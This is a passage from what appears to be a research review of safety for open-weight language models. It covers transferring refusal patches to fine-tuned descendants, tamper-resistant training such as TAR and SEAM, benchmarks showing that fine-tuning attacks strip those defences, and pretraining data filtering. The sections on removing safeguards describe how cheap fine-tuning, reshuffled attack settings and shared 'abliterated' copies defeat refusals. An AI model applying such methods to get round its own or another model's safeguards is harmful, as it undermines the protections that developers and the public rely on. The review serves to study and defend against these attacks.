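| Patched descendant, k = 1.5 | (5, 4) | (2, 3) |

When the changes are compatible, the patched descendant does its task and refuses harmful requests. When they conflict, a patch at normal strength leaves it doing neither well enough. Raising the strength, k, to 1.5 restores the refusals but returns the first weight to 2, which erases everything the model learned from fine-tuning. The patch works on the original model in both cases, so the developer's tests on that model wouldn't reveal the conflict.

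Multiplying the matching numbers in t and d and adding the results gives a simple measure of conflict. It is 0 for the compatible changes, which mathematicians call orthogonal, and −8 for the conflicting ones. In a real model, each ability depends on many weights, so this measure is only a rough guide and the maintainer has to test the patched model.

Moving a patch this way requires the two models to have the same architecture, or their lists of weights won't line up. The descendant also has to come from the model the patch was made for, because the weight at a given position can serve different purposes in two models trained separately, even if they have the same layout. Finally, the patch must not interfere much with the fine-tuning.

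A safety patch may interfere little with a fine-tuned model. *Decoupling Safety into Orthogonal Subspace* (2025) examined refusal training with LoRA (low-rank adaptation), a common way to train a small adapter instead of the whole model. The resulting changes were largely orthogonal to what the model's existing weights do, while refusal training that changed all the weights interfered more. But a maintainer's fine-tuning also changes the model, and a patch that is orthogonal to the original weights can still conflict with those changes.

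### Restoring lost refusals

In *Language Models are Homer Simpson!*, Bhardwaj, Do and Poria (2024) used this arithmetic to restore refusals in fine-tuned versions of Llama 2. They made the patch for their method, RESTA, by training a copy of the chat model to answer 100 harmful questions and subtracting the copy's weights from the chat model's. They didn't use the simpler option of subtracting the pretrained model's weights because that difference also contains much of what the chat model learned about being helpful.

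They added half the patch (k = 0.5) to five versions of the model, which they had fine-tuned for code, for maths, or for following instructions in English, Chinese or Hindi. The patch greatly reduced harmful answers in all five, but worked less well when the questions were in another language. Two of the versions gave harmful answers to 54% of questions in Vietnamese before the patch and 27% after, compared with 10% for the original model.

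Farn and colleagues used no patch at all. They took a weighted average of the original and the descendant:

(1 − λ)·B + λ·(B + t) = B + λ·t

As the right-hand side shows, this kind of merging just shrinks the changes from fine-tuning. Keeping 50% to 60% of them worked best. Doing so removed most of the harmful answers and slightly improved performance on some tasks, so the fine-tuning had apparently moved the weights further than the tasks required.

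Merging a fine-tuned model with the original can restore only the safety that the original had, and Farn and colleagues warn that the merged model may also inherit the original's unsafe behaviour. To correct a fault in the original, a maintainer would have to merge the fine-tuned model with the patched version, which gives B + λ·t + (1 − λ)·d. At λ = 0.5, the merged model would get half of the patch and keep half of the fine-tuning. Farn and colleagues didn't test this combination, and half of the patch may not be enough to correct the fault.

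Safe LoRA, by Hsu, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Safe LoRA*, removes only selected parts of the fine-tuning. For each layer, it subtracts the pretrained model's weights from the chat model's to get a matrix V, which represents what post-training changed. It then calculates the part of the fine-tuning that V's columns can express, called its projection:

t′ = C·t, where C = V(VᵀV)⁻¹Vᵀ

Hsu and colleagues compare each layer's fine-tuning update with its projection onto the direction of post-training. If the two point in nearly the same direction, they leave the layer as it is. If the similarity falls below a chosen threshold, they replace the update with the projection. They assume that fine-tuning does its damage where it departs most from post-training. They had to project about 11% of the layers in Llama 2 and up to 35% in Llama 3.

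Safe LoRA needs no training or data, but it does need both the pretrained and chat versions of the original model. *SafeMERGE* (2025), which compared Safe LoRA with a related method, built the projection from each model's own two versions, so a maintainer can't simply reuse a projection made for another model family.

Safe LoRA had mixed results when two other teams compared it with their own methods. In *NLSR*, Yi, Zheng and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3 on maths problems with 5% harmful examples mixed in. Safe LoRA removed few of the harmful answers and nearly halved the model's accuracy. Their method, which transplants only the neurons most important for safety from an especially safe reference model, cut harmful answers from 53% to 15% without reducing accuracy. In tests by Wang and colleagues, Safe LoRA barely reduced the accuracy of their larger Qwen2.5 model, but it lowered the rate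 of harmful answers by only seven percentage points.

### Patches made for reuse

SafeGene, by Wang and colleagues, is an adapter that a developer makes once for each original model. The developer weakens the safety training in a copy of the model, then trains the adapter to make the copy behave like the safe version again. The adapter keeps its changes only in layers that respond more strongly to harmful text than to harmless text.

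For each descendant, the maintainer relearns one number per layer, in effect that layer's own k, from a few safety examples in the descendant's field. This last step may be optional, because leaving every k at 1 on the larger Qwen2.5 model made the rate of harmful answers only 1.0 to 1.6 points higher than relearning did. The choice of model matters much more. The adapter cut the rate of harmful answers by 22 points on the smaller Qwen2.5 model but by only four on Llama 3.

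HyperSafe attaches a small side network that determines which prompts to refuse, without changing the descendant's weights. To avoid training a side network for every descendant, Aliev and colleagues trained a hypernetwork, a network that outputs another network's weights. They fine-tuned the original on 18 datasets and trained a side network for each resulting model. They then trained the hypernetwork to predict each side network's weights from the corresponding model's activations.

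To protect a new descendant, a maintainer runs 50 prompts from the model's field through it, averages the activations at each layer and gives these averages to the hypernetwork. The hypernetwork then generates a side network that adds 3% to 4% to the model's size. The side network uses the descendant's activations to score each prompt from 0 to 1, and prompts that score too high are refused. On two of the test collections, it caught nearly every harmful prompt, while the general-purpose Llama Guard 4 missed 6.5% of one and 6.7% of the other.

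Those results are nearly perfect, but HyperSafe is closer to a guard made for one model than to a repair. The descendant is as unsafe as before if someone runs it without the side network. The tests used standard lists of harmful prompts, so they don't show how well the side network would work against jailbreaks written to get past it. The developer also has to do a lot of preparation for each original model, and the method became much less effective when the team left more than four of the 18 datasets out of the hypernetwork's training.

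Li, He and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, address descendants whose makers used harmful training data, whether by accident or on purpose. The developer prepares the patch, φ, by repeating two steps:

θ ← θ − a·∇L(θ; harmful examples and ordinary tasks)

φ ← φ − b·∇L(θ + φ; refusals and ordinary tasks)

θ starts as the original's weights and φ starts at zero. ∇L is the direction in which the loss rises fastest, and a and b set the size of each step. The upper line makes a simulated descendant behave slightly worse. The lower line adjusts the patch until this worse model refuses harmful requests again and still does its tasks. The developer alternates the two to train one patch against many degrees of damage.

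A copy of Llama 3.1 fine-tuned on harmful data gave safe answers to about 10% of harmful requests. A patch trained only on the original model raised that to 16%, and the full method raised it to 100%. So a developer who trains and tests a patch only on the original, as is usual, can't assume it will help badly damaged descendants.

The same experiments show the conflict between t and d in real models. As the team strengthened RESTA's patch, safe answers from a harmfully trained copy rose from 10.5% to 74.4%, but a harmless copy's score for summarising conversations fell from 50.4% to 6.3%. TRACE raised safe answers from the harmful copy to 99.7% and left the harmless copy's score at 50.4%.

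The table below shows the methods' main results. They come from different tests, so they can't be used to rank the methods. The Safe LoRA results are from the maths experiment by Yi and colleagues, and the merging results are from the medical model.

| Method | Models (billions of weights) | Harmful answers before and after | Effect on the task | What the maintainer needs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RESTA | Llama 2 (7) | 34% → 13% after LoRA; 22% → 5% after full fine-tuning | Scores fall by 2.4% after LoRA and 0.5% after full fine-tuning | The patch |
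| Safe LoRA | Llama 3 (8) | 53% → 45% | Accuracy falls from 51% to 27% | The original's pretrained and chat weights |
| Merging | Llama 3 (8) | 39% → 4% | No change | The original's weights and test examples for the task |
| SafeGene | Five models (1.5 to 9) | 40% → 28% | No change on average | The adapter and a few safety examples |
| HyperSafe | Llama 3 (8), Qwen2 (7) | 22% → 0.1%; 19% → 0.1% | Accuracy falls by 0.8 and 0.2 points | The hypernetwork and 50 prompts from the model's field |
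| TRACE | Llama 3.1 (8), Qwen3.5 (9) | 80–99% → 0–6% | Changes of up to 1.7 points | The patch |

Merging is an attractive first step for a well-meaning maintainer who still has the original model's weights, because it requires no safety data and very little computing. TRACE has the best results on badly damaged models, but Li and colleagues measured its safety only on descendants whose training data included harmful examples. They also leave over-refusal of borderline requests to later work.

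All of these experiments measured how often models answer harmful requests. They don't show whether a patch for an agent's conduct, such as one that stops it from deleting files without permission, would transfer equally well. Refusal depends on a small part of a model's internal activity, which may make it unusually easy to restore with a few changes.

### Getting maintainers to apply a patch

Even a patch that transfers perfectly has no effect until a descendant's maintainer hears about it, applies it and checks that the model still works. Suppose, for illustration, that 40% of maintainers hear about a patch, half of those apply it, and 80% of the patched models pass testing and go into use. The patch then reaches 16% of descendants. A perfect transfer method would raise the pass rate to 100%, but the patch would still reach only 20% of descendants. Telling every maintainer about the existing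 patch would let it reach 40%, if the other rates stayed the same.

A developer may have trouble finding out whom to tell about a fix, because the links between models that Laufer and colleagues used depend on what uploaders choose to record. A descendant's model card (the page that describes it) is also, on average, about half as long as its parent's, and about 30% of descendants have cards with phrases such as "automatically generated". A user reading such a card may not be able to tell which version of the original the model came from, or whether anyone has patched it.

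Licences don't reliably pass on a duty to update either. Laufer and colleagues found that about 15% of descendants had a different licence from their parent. The changes tended to be from restrictive licences to permissive ones, and some apparently broke the parent's terms. Stable Diffusion 1.5's licence, for example, asks people to use the latest version, but someone who downloads a descendant under a permissive licence may never see that request.

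Laufer and colleagues recorded Hugging Face at a single point in time, so we can't tell from their data how often maintainers rebuild their models after the original changes. Researchers could find out by following the same model families for several months after a developer releases a corrected original.

A patch can be added to a model even after several rounds of fine-tuning by different maintainers. If one maintainer fine-tuned the original and another fine-tuned the result, the final model is B + t₁ + t₂, and its maintainer can add k·d without waiting for the model in between to be patched. But each round of fine-tuning could introduce changes that conflict with the patch.

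Testing is likely to take much longer than patching. For Garcia-Gasulla and colleagues, testing took much longer than training. A hobbyist who fine-tuned a model over a weekend and has moved on is unlikely to do that work. A company whose product depends on a descendant has more reason to do it, while people who made a descendant to remove the original model's safeguards have none.

Model-sharing sites and hosting companies could do part of the patching for maintainers. If a fine-tuned model's page lists the original it was built from, and a patch for that original exists, the site could automatically create a patched copy and offer it beside the old one. The maintainer would still have to check that the copy performs its task, but would not have to find the patch or learn how to apply it.

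### Models fine-tuned on a provider's own service

Getting fixes adopted is much less of a problem when customers fine-tune a model through its provider. The customer uploads training data, and the provider trains the model and serves it through an API. The provider has the weights of every model fine-tuned this way and knows which original each came from, so it can patch all of them, including those whose owners have stopped paying attention.

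Li and colleagues designed TRACE to patch models that customers have already fine-tuned from the original. Preparing the patch took about 21 minutes, and applying it took 0.41 seconds per model, not counting the time to load and save the weights. At that rate, a provider could patch 10,000 customers' models in a little over an hour. Some customers train their models for much longer than others, but at least 98.7% of the patched models' answers were still safe when simulated customers went through their harmful data 30 times.

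The provider still has to find out whether each patched model does what the customer wants. It can run general tests on all of them, but perhaps only the customer knows what counts as a good summary of an insurance claim. If the provider replaces the weights without notice, a customer's product may behave differently. If it waits for customers to test and approve the patch, the unpatched models stay in use, and some customers will never reply. The provider could put a guard in front of all the models in the meantime and set a date after which it will patch them even without approval.

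## Do fixes survive deliberate removal?

Fixes to an open-weight model rarely survive a deliberate attempt to remove them. Some training methods meant to make safeguards tamper-resistant do slow an attacker down, but outside testers have broken most of the ones they tried, often with small changes to the original tests. Removing safeguards is also riskier in larger models, because they have more dangerous knowledge.

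### What the attacker has and wants

The attacker here has the model's weights and wants to remove the safeguard. They can change any weight, train the model on anything, and keep trying on a private machine where the developer can't see them. They need a model that answers harmful requests and answers them well. A defence can therefore work in two ways, which *A Few Steps Further* (Zloczower, Lenga and colleagues, 2026) calls anchoring and self-destruction. Anchoring is meant to keep the model from becoming harmful, and self-destruction is meant to make it useless if it does.

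Ordinary refusal training can be removed at little cost. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* (2026) cites an experiment in which Lermen and colleagues undid the safety training of a Llama 2 model with 70 billion weights for under $200 of computing.

A defence doesn't have to hold forever, since anyone with enough computing power could train an unsafe model from scratch. *Selective Capability Removal in Open-Weight Models* (Proud and Fram, 2026) describes the practical goal as making the dangerous ability as expensive as possible to recover without destroying closely related useful skills. Proud and Fram both work at Reflection, which develops open-weight models.

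### Training against a simulated attacker

The best-known anchoring method is TAR (tampering attack resistance), which Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024), in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, built from two nested loops. The developer first gives the model an ordinary safeguard, such as unlearning. An inner loop then plays the attacker and fine-tunes a copy of the model to remove the safeguard. An outer loop adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would achieve less. The outer loop minimises

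λ_TR · E[ L_TR(attack(θ)) ] + λ_retain · L_retain(θ)

Here θ is the model's weights and attack(θ) is what they become after a simulated attack. E is the average over attacks drawn at random from a prepared set. L_TR, the tamper-resistance loss, is low when the attacked copy is still safe. L_retain is low when the unattacked model predicts ordinary text well and its internal activity on that text stays close to what it was before this training. The two λs set how much each goal counts.

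Suppose a model has a single weight and refuses harmful requests when that weight is at least 3. It starts at 3.5, and a simulated attack lowers it by 2, to 1.5. The outer loop raises the original weight to 5, so that the attacked copy ends at 3 and still refuses. The retain loss penalizes this change if it makes ordinary answers worse. But an attacker who trains twice as long lowers the weight by 4, to 1, and the model no longer refuses. With billions of weights, the outer loop can also search for settings from which attacks progress slowly, which is better than only moving the weights further from the point where refusals stop.

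Working out exactly how each original weight affects the result of a whole attack would take too much computing. As a shortcut, TAR calculates which change would make the attacked copy safer and applies that change to the original model.

The choice of L_TR mattered a great deal. An earlier approach rewarded the model for maximising the attacker's loss. The model learned to make the loss rise sharply in the first few steps of an attack, but the loss then fell again and the attack succeeded. For dangerous knowledge, Tamirisa and colleagues instead rewarded the attacked copy for being as uncertain as possible about the next token, which eventually held back the simulated attack throughout. For refusals, they used the loss from direct preference optimisation.

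TAR was tested on the eight-billion-weight Llama 3, with simulated attacks of 64 steps and 750 outer-loop updates. The table compares it with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles a model's activations. Each WMDP score after attack is an average over up to 26 fine-tuning attacks, and guessing would score 25%.

| Subject | WMDP score, undefended | RMU, before and after attack | TAR, before and after attack | General knowledge, undefended and with TAR |
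|---|---|---|---|---|
| Biology | 70.5% | 31.2% → 64.9% | 28.1% → 35.2% | 67.3% → 54.7% |
| Chemistry | 47.8% | 27.5% → 46.0% | 28.4% → 27.1% | 68.2% → 56.5% |
| Cybersecurity | 46.4% | 29.5% → 42.2% | 23.6% → 28.6% | 68.2% → 60.7% |

On these averages, TAR looks far stronger than RMU, though it lowered the model's general knowledge score by about 11 points. TAR was much less effective at preserving refusals. After fine-tuning attacks, jailbreaks succeeded 63.9% of the time against the TAR model and 72.5% against the ordinary one. The TAR model's conversation score had also dropped from 8.1 to 6.3 out of 10.

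### Making the attack ruin the model

Henderson and colleagues proposed self-destructing models in 2023. Wang, Zhu and Wang (2025), in *Self-Destructive Language Models*, developed the idea for language models in a method called SEAM, which minimises

L = L_ul + α·L_up + β·cos(g_a, g_b)

The vector g_a is the gradient of the loss on harmful answers, which is the direction of weight change that raises that loss fastest, and g_b is the gradient of the loss on ordinary tasks. The cosine of the angle between them is 1 when they point the same way and −1 when they point in opposite directions. Training pushes the cosine towards −1, so that weight changes that make the model better at harmful answers also make it worse at ordinary tasks.

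For example, let g_a be (2, 1) and g_b be (−2, −1). An attacker lowers the harmful loss by moving against g_a, say by (−0.2, −0.1). To a first approximation, that step cuts the harmful loss by 0.5 and raises the loss on ordinary tasks by the same amount.

A short attack might succeed before this damage adds up. The term L_ul starts the model off worse at predicting harmful answers, so an attacker needs more steps. L_up is the loss on refusals of the same harmful requests, and it helps keep the model stable. The constants α and β balance the terms. In tests by Wang and colleagues, mild attacks left the model mostly harmless and strong ones made it collapse.

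TAR and SEAM are both designed to resist attackers who fine-tune the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* (Kuo, Smith and Yadav, 2026) tested two simple attacks that involve no fine-tuning. The defended models' rate of harmful answers rose from mostly under 10% to between 16% and 96%, depending on the model and the test.

### How the early claims fared

The first version of the TAR paper claimed resistance to attacks of up to 5,000 steps. *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (Qi, Wei and colleagues, 2025) then repeated the tests of TAR and of RepNoise, a defence that pushes a model's activations on harmful text towards random noise. A later version of the TAR paper claims resistance to attacks of only hundreds of steps.

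Qi and colleagues first repeated the original attacks with only small changes. The original RepNoise tests had always fed the attack its training data in the same order. When Qi and colleagues shuffled the data and ran the attack five times, the worst run at two of the three learning rates left the defended model almost as harmful as an undefended one. For TAR, they repeated three of the original attacks five times each with different random seeds (the numbers that fix a program's random choices). The original paper had reported that two of these attacks failed completely and that the third restored the biology score to about 45%. In the new runs, the highest score for each attack was above 60%, close to the undefended model's score.

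Switching to a widely used training program, or slightly changing the training settings, made the attacks succeed more consistently. One version of TAR failed without any attack. It scored at the level of guessing on bare multiple-choice questions, but above 45% when the researchers put the same questions in Llama 3's normal chat format. A second version fixed this but became oversensitive to harmless biology questions.

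Qi and colleagues also found that TAR seemed to rely on making training unstable in the first few steps of an attack, which hinders the attacker but doesn't remove the dangerous knowledge. Fine-tuning on text about the harmless biology that TAR was supposed to preserve also brought back much of that knowledge, as happens with ordinary unlearning.

Averaging the results hid some of these weaknesses. Of the 28 attacks in the original biology test, 20 were the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings. An attacker needs only one attack to work. If each of 20 attempts had an independent 10% chance of success, the defence would stop 90% of them on average, but the attacker would still have an 88% chance of succeeding at least once.

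Qi and colleagues want developers to make narrower claims, like the ratings on household safes. A safe rated TL-15 has withstood an expert with common burglary tools for 15 minutes. Buyers understand that the safe can still be opened, and they can decide whether 15 minutes is enough.

Zloczower and colleagues studied what happens when an attacker keeps fine-tuning a defended model. They sorted 15 defences by how each represents the attacker during training, and found that all of them prepare for something limited, such as a small change to the weights or a short simulated attack. They then tested six of the defences on four open-weight models at three learning rates, fine-tuning each on 9,000 harmful examples for three passes through the data. All 72 defended models were more harmful after fine-tuning than at release. Their scores on StrongREJECT, which rates answers to harmful requests from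 0 to 1 by how compliant, specific and convincing they are, rose by an average of 0.37.

Some defences held up better than others. One, VAA, kept harmfulness low throughout on the Zephyr model. In several other runs, the model lost general ability as it became harmful, which is a partial success for the defender. A developer can't fix the problem just by training for longer too, because the developer has to stop at release, while the attacker chooses how long to train after seeing the result.

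Simulating a longer attack helps somewhat. *Defending Against Malicious Finetuning by Scaling Train-time Adversarial Attacks* (2026) describes PATCHER, which runs a 300-step attack, records the total change in the weights, and reuses that change for up to 1,000 defensive updates instead of simulating a new attack each time. After an attack on a small Qwen2.5 model, 18% of answers were harmful with PATCHER, compared with 56% with ordinary safety training and 91% with TAR. PATCHER took 1.5 to 2.3 times as long to train as the ordinary method. Its advantage nearly vanished when the attack used a different collection of harmful examples (71% against 76%), and weakened as the attacker's dataset grew. These results come from PATCHER's developers, and outside testing has tended to find smaller benefits than developers report.

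Preparing for one kind of tampering also doesn't seem to protect against another. Proud and Fram trained models to keep refusing after one kind of direct edit to the weights. These models still refused at least 89% of the time after that edit, while models with plain refusal training stopped refusing altogether. Under harmful fine-tuning, both sets of models had lost their refusals by the first check, after eight training steps.

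The two researchers also tried decoys. They trained a model to refuse certain geography questions and, if someone removed the refusals, to give a plausible wrong answer. The model still had the facts, though. When given a list of possible answers that included the right one, it picked the right one 91% of the time, compared with 96% for an untouched model. An attacker would have gained little from this particular test, because the weaker model that wrote the lists did about as well by itself.

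### A common test

Every team had chosen its own attacks and measures, so nobody could say which defence was best. In *TamperBench*, Hossain, Kowal and colleagues (2026) built a common test and applied it to 21 open-weight models with up to eight billion weights, including five versions of Llama 3 with added defences. They tampered with each model in nine ways. Two were harmless fine-tuning, which can weaken refusals by accident. Six were malicious fine-tuning, and one altered the model's internal activity while it ran.

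For each pair of model and attack, the team searched through 40 combinations of settings and kept the most harmful result that lost no more than 10% of the model's original score on MMLU-Pro, a hard test of general knowledge and reasoning. Without this limit, the search tends to produce badly damaged models. One Qwen3 model became very compliant, but its accuracy fell from 59% to 18%.

Even with the limit, every model scored above 0.74 on StrongREJECT under at least one attack. Undefended models with seven or eight billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.90. In smaller experiments, models with 32 and 70 billion weights reached 0.86 to 0.93, so the larger models were no more resistant.

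TAR did best among the ready-made defended models. It lowered the worst score by 0.12 from the undefended model's 0.88, but its MMLU-Pro accuracy before any attack was about 18%, compared with 45% for the undefended model. Part of that loss came from not giving answers in the requested format. CRL, which trains a model to keep its internal responses to harmful and harmless text apart, preserved the model's abilities. It made harmless fine-tuning less damaging, lowering the average score from 0.35 to 0.26, but made almost no difference against malicious attacks.

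The team also applied seven defences to three models itself, in case the ready-made versions were poor examples. Most results were much the same. The encouraging ones came from a weaker attack, limited to 64 steps with 2% harmful data. The team tuned the settings of a defence called Booster, which then cut the score on Qwen3 from 0.56 to 0.07. Against the full-strength version of that attack, neither Booster nor TAR brought the score below 0.82 on any model.

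Hossain and colleagues cite a review by Casper and colleagues that found the same pattern across the field. Papers proposing defences often report resistance to thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, but outside testers had confirmed resistance to several hundred at most. TamperBench covers only defences based on refusal, so it doesn't test models that never learned the dangerous material.

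### The safety gap

How much a failed safeguard matters depends on what it was holding back. Dombrowski, Bowen and colleagues (2025), in *The Safety Gap Toolkit*, call this the safety gap, the difference between a model's dangerous capability with its safeguards and without them. The team, at the research organisation FAR.AI, estimates

effective dangerous capability = accuracy on WMDP × share of dangerous requests answered

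The first factor represents the knowledge contained in the model, and the second represents how much of it the model will provide. Both were measured for Llama 3 models with one billion to 405 billion weights, before and after their safeguards were removed.

Accuracy on the biology questions rose from about 55% for the smallest model to about 85% for the largest, and removing the safeguards barely changed it. Most of the original models answered fewer than 5% of dangerous requests, but the stripped ones answered up to 95%. Suppose each model is scored by multiplying its accuracy by the share of dangerous requests it answers. If that share went from 5% to 95% for both the smallest and largest models, the gap between the original and stripped scores would be 0.50 for the smallest and 0.77 for the largest. With safeguards in place, both would score below 0.05, so a test of the released versions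 would make the two look about equally safe.

The gap also grew with model size in Alibaba's Qwen 2.5 family. Two families are too few to establish a general rule, and the formula is crude. Dombrowski and colleagues note that it could overestimate the danger, since a model may be worse at dangerous questions than at WMDP's harmless substitutes.

Later evidence from cybersecurity supports this. *Cleave* (2026) tested open-weight models stripped of their refusals on hacking benchmarks and live vulnerable systems. The stripped models did better when the original models were more capable. GLM-5.3 is a recent example of how capable a stripped model can be. It complied with every harmful request after Anthropic's researchers removed its refusals.

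So a developer who wants to know how dangerous an open-weight release could be has to test a copy with its safeguards removed. For this reason, *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) recommends including malicious fine-tuning in worst-case assessments. Few developers publish such tests. Casper and colleagues knew of only one leading open-weight release, gpt-oss, whose developer had reported them.

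### Is it worth raising the attacker's costs?

A defence that an expert can break in a week may still stop people who aren't experts. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* expects that many users of open-weight models will lack the skill or incentive to remove safeguards, though it raises concerns about highly motivated attackers. Someone who has to tune an attack for days may also give up, make a mistake or settle for a damaged model.

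Only one person has to remove a model's safeguards, because that person can share the stripped copy with everyone else. Suppose 10,000 people want such a copy, and a defence raises the cost of making one from $200 to $20,000. Nearly all of them would be priced out if each had to do the work, but if one does it and posts the result, the cost is $2 per person and the other 9,999 need no skill. The thousands of "abliterated" and "uncensored" models on Hugging Face suggest that people are happy to share. *Cleave* also warns that companies may unknowingly download tampered weights from public sites.

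An attacker can also choose a different model, so hardening one does little to prevent misuse if a comparable model without the defence is available. The defence also makes the hardened model less capable for its honest users, and with TAR that loss would be large.

I think the case for partial resistance is narrower than its developers usually claim. It can delay the first copy with the safeguards removed, which gives defenders some time if the model is ahead of its rivals. It may also help people who want to keep a model's refusals when they fine-tune it for ordinary purposes. The results for CRL suggest some benefit there, and that benefit remains even if someone else deliberately removes the safeguards from their own copy. But a delay of days or weeks isn't a good enough reason to publish the weights of a model that could give serious help with a biological weapon.

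### Copies that are already out

Tamper-resistant training has to happen before the attacker downloads the model. TAR and SEAM start from a finished model, so a developer could apply either to a model it has already released and publish the hardened version. But anyone who wants to remove the safeguards can start from the original version, so for open-weight models these methods mostly protect future releases.

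Hosted models are different because the provider can replace the weights. *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)* cites work by Zhan and colleagues, who removed a closed model's protections through its fine-tuning service. The provider of such a service could start all later fine-tuning jobs from a hardened model. It could also inspect customers' training data and limit how long they train, so a defence that lasts only a few hundred fine-tuning steps might be enough.

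## Is safety built in during pretraining more durable?

Keeping dangerous knowledge out of a model during pretraining has proved more durable than removing it afterwards. In one experiment, models pretrained without documents on dangerous biology withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning meant to teach them the missing material. Developers can also use pretraining to shape how a model behaves. Part of that effect lasts through post-training, but it protects much less against deliberate tampering.

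Developers can keep a model from learning something by leaving text out of its pretraining data, but to make it behave well they mostly add text, since bad behaviour can emerge without documents that teach it.

### Filtering out dangerous documents

O'Brien and colleagues wanted to keep models from learning the material behind WMDP's biology questions, which stand in for real weapons knowledge. Their training data contained more than 400 million documents, so checking each one with an AI model would have been expensive. They filtered in stages:

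1. A language model went through 24,453 documents on the unwanted subject and listed terms typical of them. This produced a blocklist of about 6,000 terms.
2. An ordinary program searched every document for those terms. About 92% of the documents contained fewer than two and went straight into the training data.
3. A small classifier, trained on about 198,000 labelled documents, scored the rest. The team left out those that scored above a threshold.

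The classifier took less than 1% as much computing as training the model. The team also tried a stricter filter that skipped the classifier and dropped every document the search had flagged, which removed 8.4% of the documents in the main part of pretraining. To keep the comparison fair, they trained each model on 550 billion tokens, whether or not its data had been filtered.

The filtered models did as well as the unfiltered one on tests of common sense, reading and academic subjects other than biology. Testing their knowledge of dangerous biology took more care, because always picking the longest answer gets 46% of the WMDP biology questions right. The team removed questions that other models could answer from the options alone, and added a version of the test that never showed the options. The filtered models scored at chance on that version.

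O'Brien and colleagues compared filtering with circuit breaking, one of the strongest safeguards that developers can add after pretraining. Circuit breaking trains small adapters to point a model's activations on harmful text in a direction unrelated to the original one, so that later layers can't use them. Before any tampering, the two methods worked about equally well, with circuit breaking slightly ahead when the model saw the answer options and filtering slightly ahead when it didn't.

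The team fine-tuned the models on 305 million tokens of text about the unwanted subject, which took about 17 hours on two chips. They estimate that filtering the pretraining data withstood more than ten times as much of this training as safeguards added later. Harmless fine-tuning on Wikipedia text quickly made circuit breaking, one of the later safeguards, ineffective, but it didn't change the filtered models' scores. A company that adapts a filtered model to its own work is therefore unlikely to restore the dangerous knowledge by accident.

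The likely reason is that a model with circuit breaking still contains the facts, so further training only has to make them usable again, while a model pretrained on filtered data has to learn them.

10,000 steps is still a low computational barrier, since an attacker who can run 100 steps can probably run many more. Good training data may be harder to get. The WMDP questions and accompanying documents cost over $200,000 to make, and they cover only harmless substitutes for dangerous material. The 10,000-step figure also comes from the filter's developers, who think other attacks would probably work better than the ones they tried.

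### A weaker result at Anthropic

Filtering had a smaller effect in Anthropic's test. *Enhancing Model Safety through Pretraining Data Filtering* (Chen, Tucker and colleagues, 2025) compared six ways of identifying documents about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, given written rules, did best on a set of artificial test documents, but running it on all the pretraining data would have cost too much. The team chose a much smaller classifier that did nearly as well, then pretrained pairs of models, one with the filter and one without.

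The filter lowered accuracy on WMDP questions from 33.7% to 30.8%. Since guessing would score 25%, it removed a third of the model's advantage over guessing:

(33.7 − 30.8) / (33.7 − 25) = 0.33

Scores on general knowledge, code and prose didn't fall significantly. The team didn't determine how much of the lost knowledge fine-tuning would restore, leaving that to later work.

Chen and colleagues also tried using Claude 3.5 Sonnet to recheck documents that the small classifier had flagged. Models trained with this combination scored slightly higher on the weapons questions than models trained with no filter. The team suspects that real documents differ too much from the artificial ones it had used to choose a classifier. If so, a developer can't rely on a classifier's test score and has to measure the trained model's knowledge.

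Outsiders have little chance to check how well companies filter their pretraining data. Stella Biderman, one of the researchers behind the 6.9-billion-weight models, told Fortune (2025) that public research of this kind is rare because it is expensive and slow. Large companies can afford it, she said, but they reveal very little about their pretraining.

### Filtering single tokens

If developers can only filter out whole documents, they must either drop a history of medicine that contains one dangerous paragraph or keep all of it. Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered individual tokens instead. They tried to remove medical knowledge, as a stand-in for dangerous knowledge, while preserving knowledge of biology, a neighbouring subject. Their models had 61 million to 1.8 billion parameters.

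Their classifier scores each token using the text on both sides of it, because a word such as "virus" may belong to medicine or to computing. The simpler way to treat a flagged token is to leave it in the text but ignore it when calculating the loss:

L = −Σ mₜ · log p(xₜ | x₁, …, xₜ₋₁)

Here xₜ is the token at position t, p is the probability the model gives it, and mₜ is 0 for a flagged token and 1 for any other. The model still reads the flagged tokens but is not trained to predict them. The developer can instead replace each flagged token with a placeholder, so that the model never reads it. This leaves gaps in the text but keeps more knowledge out of the model.

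Rathi and Radford measured the effect by calculating how much computing an unfiltered model would need to predict medical text as well as the filtered one did. For the largest model, this was about 1/7,000 of the computing used to train the filtered model with placeholders, and about 1/30 with document filtering. Both kinds of filtering worked better as models grew. The largest filtered models scored around chance on two medical exams. Token filtering slightly lowered biology scores and had no effect on more distant subjects.

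Durability improved much less than the factor of 7,000 might suggest. Rathi and Radford fine-tuned the largest models on medical text until the models predicted it as well as an unfiltered model did. The table compares the amount of text this took with the amount needed for a model treated with RMU, the unlearning method that scrambles activations.

| Method | Medical text needed (RMU = 1) |
|---|---|
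| RMU | 1 |
| Document filtering | 1.5 |
| Token filtering, flagged tokens left in the text | 3 |
| Token filtering, flagged tokens replaced | 13 |

The figure for document filtering is far below the tenfold advantage that O'Brien and colleagues report. The teams worked with different subjects, compared filtering with different safeguards and measured recovery differently. Both found filtering more durable, but the size of the advantage is uncertain.

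A model that knows nothing about a subject might also have trouble recognising which questions to refuse. Rathi and Radford tested this by training their models to refuse medical questions and answer others. The model trained with placeholders refused medical questions about twice as often as the unfiltered model, without refusing noticeably more of the other questions. The model trained on filtered documents refused other questions almost as often as medical ones. Filtered models also struggled to tell branches of medicine apart, so a developer couldn't easily train them to treat removed subjects differently from one another.

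### Confining knowledge to removable weights

Every filter depends on labels, which are often wrong. Shilov, Cloud and colleagues (2025) note in *Beyond Data Filtering* that the biology filter of O'Brien and colleagues caught 98% of the hazardous text (its recall), but only 44% of the text it flagged was hazardous (its precision).

Shilov and colleagues let the model train on the dangerous text but direct what it learns there into a small group of reserved weights, which they delete at the end. Their method, selective gradient masking, handles each text's gradient (the changes that training on the text would make to the weights) differently depending on whether the text is labeled dangerous.

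| Label on the text | Weights used to read it | Weights it can change |
|---|---|---|
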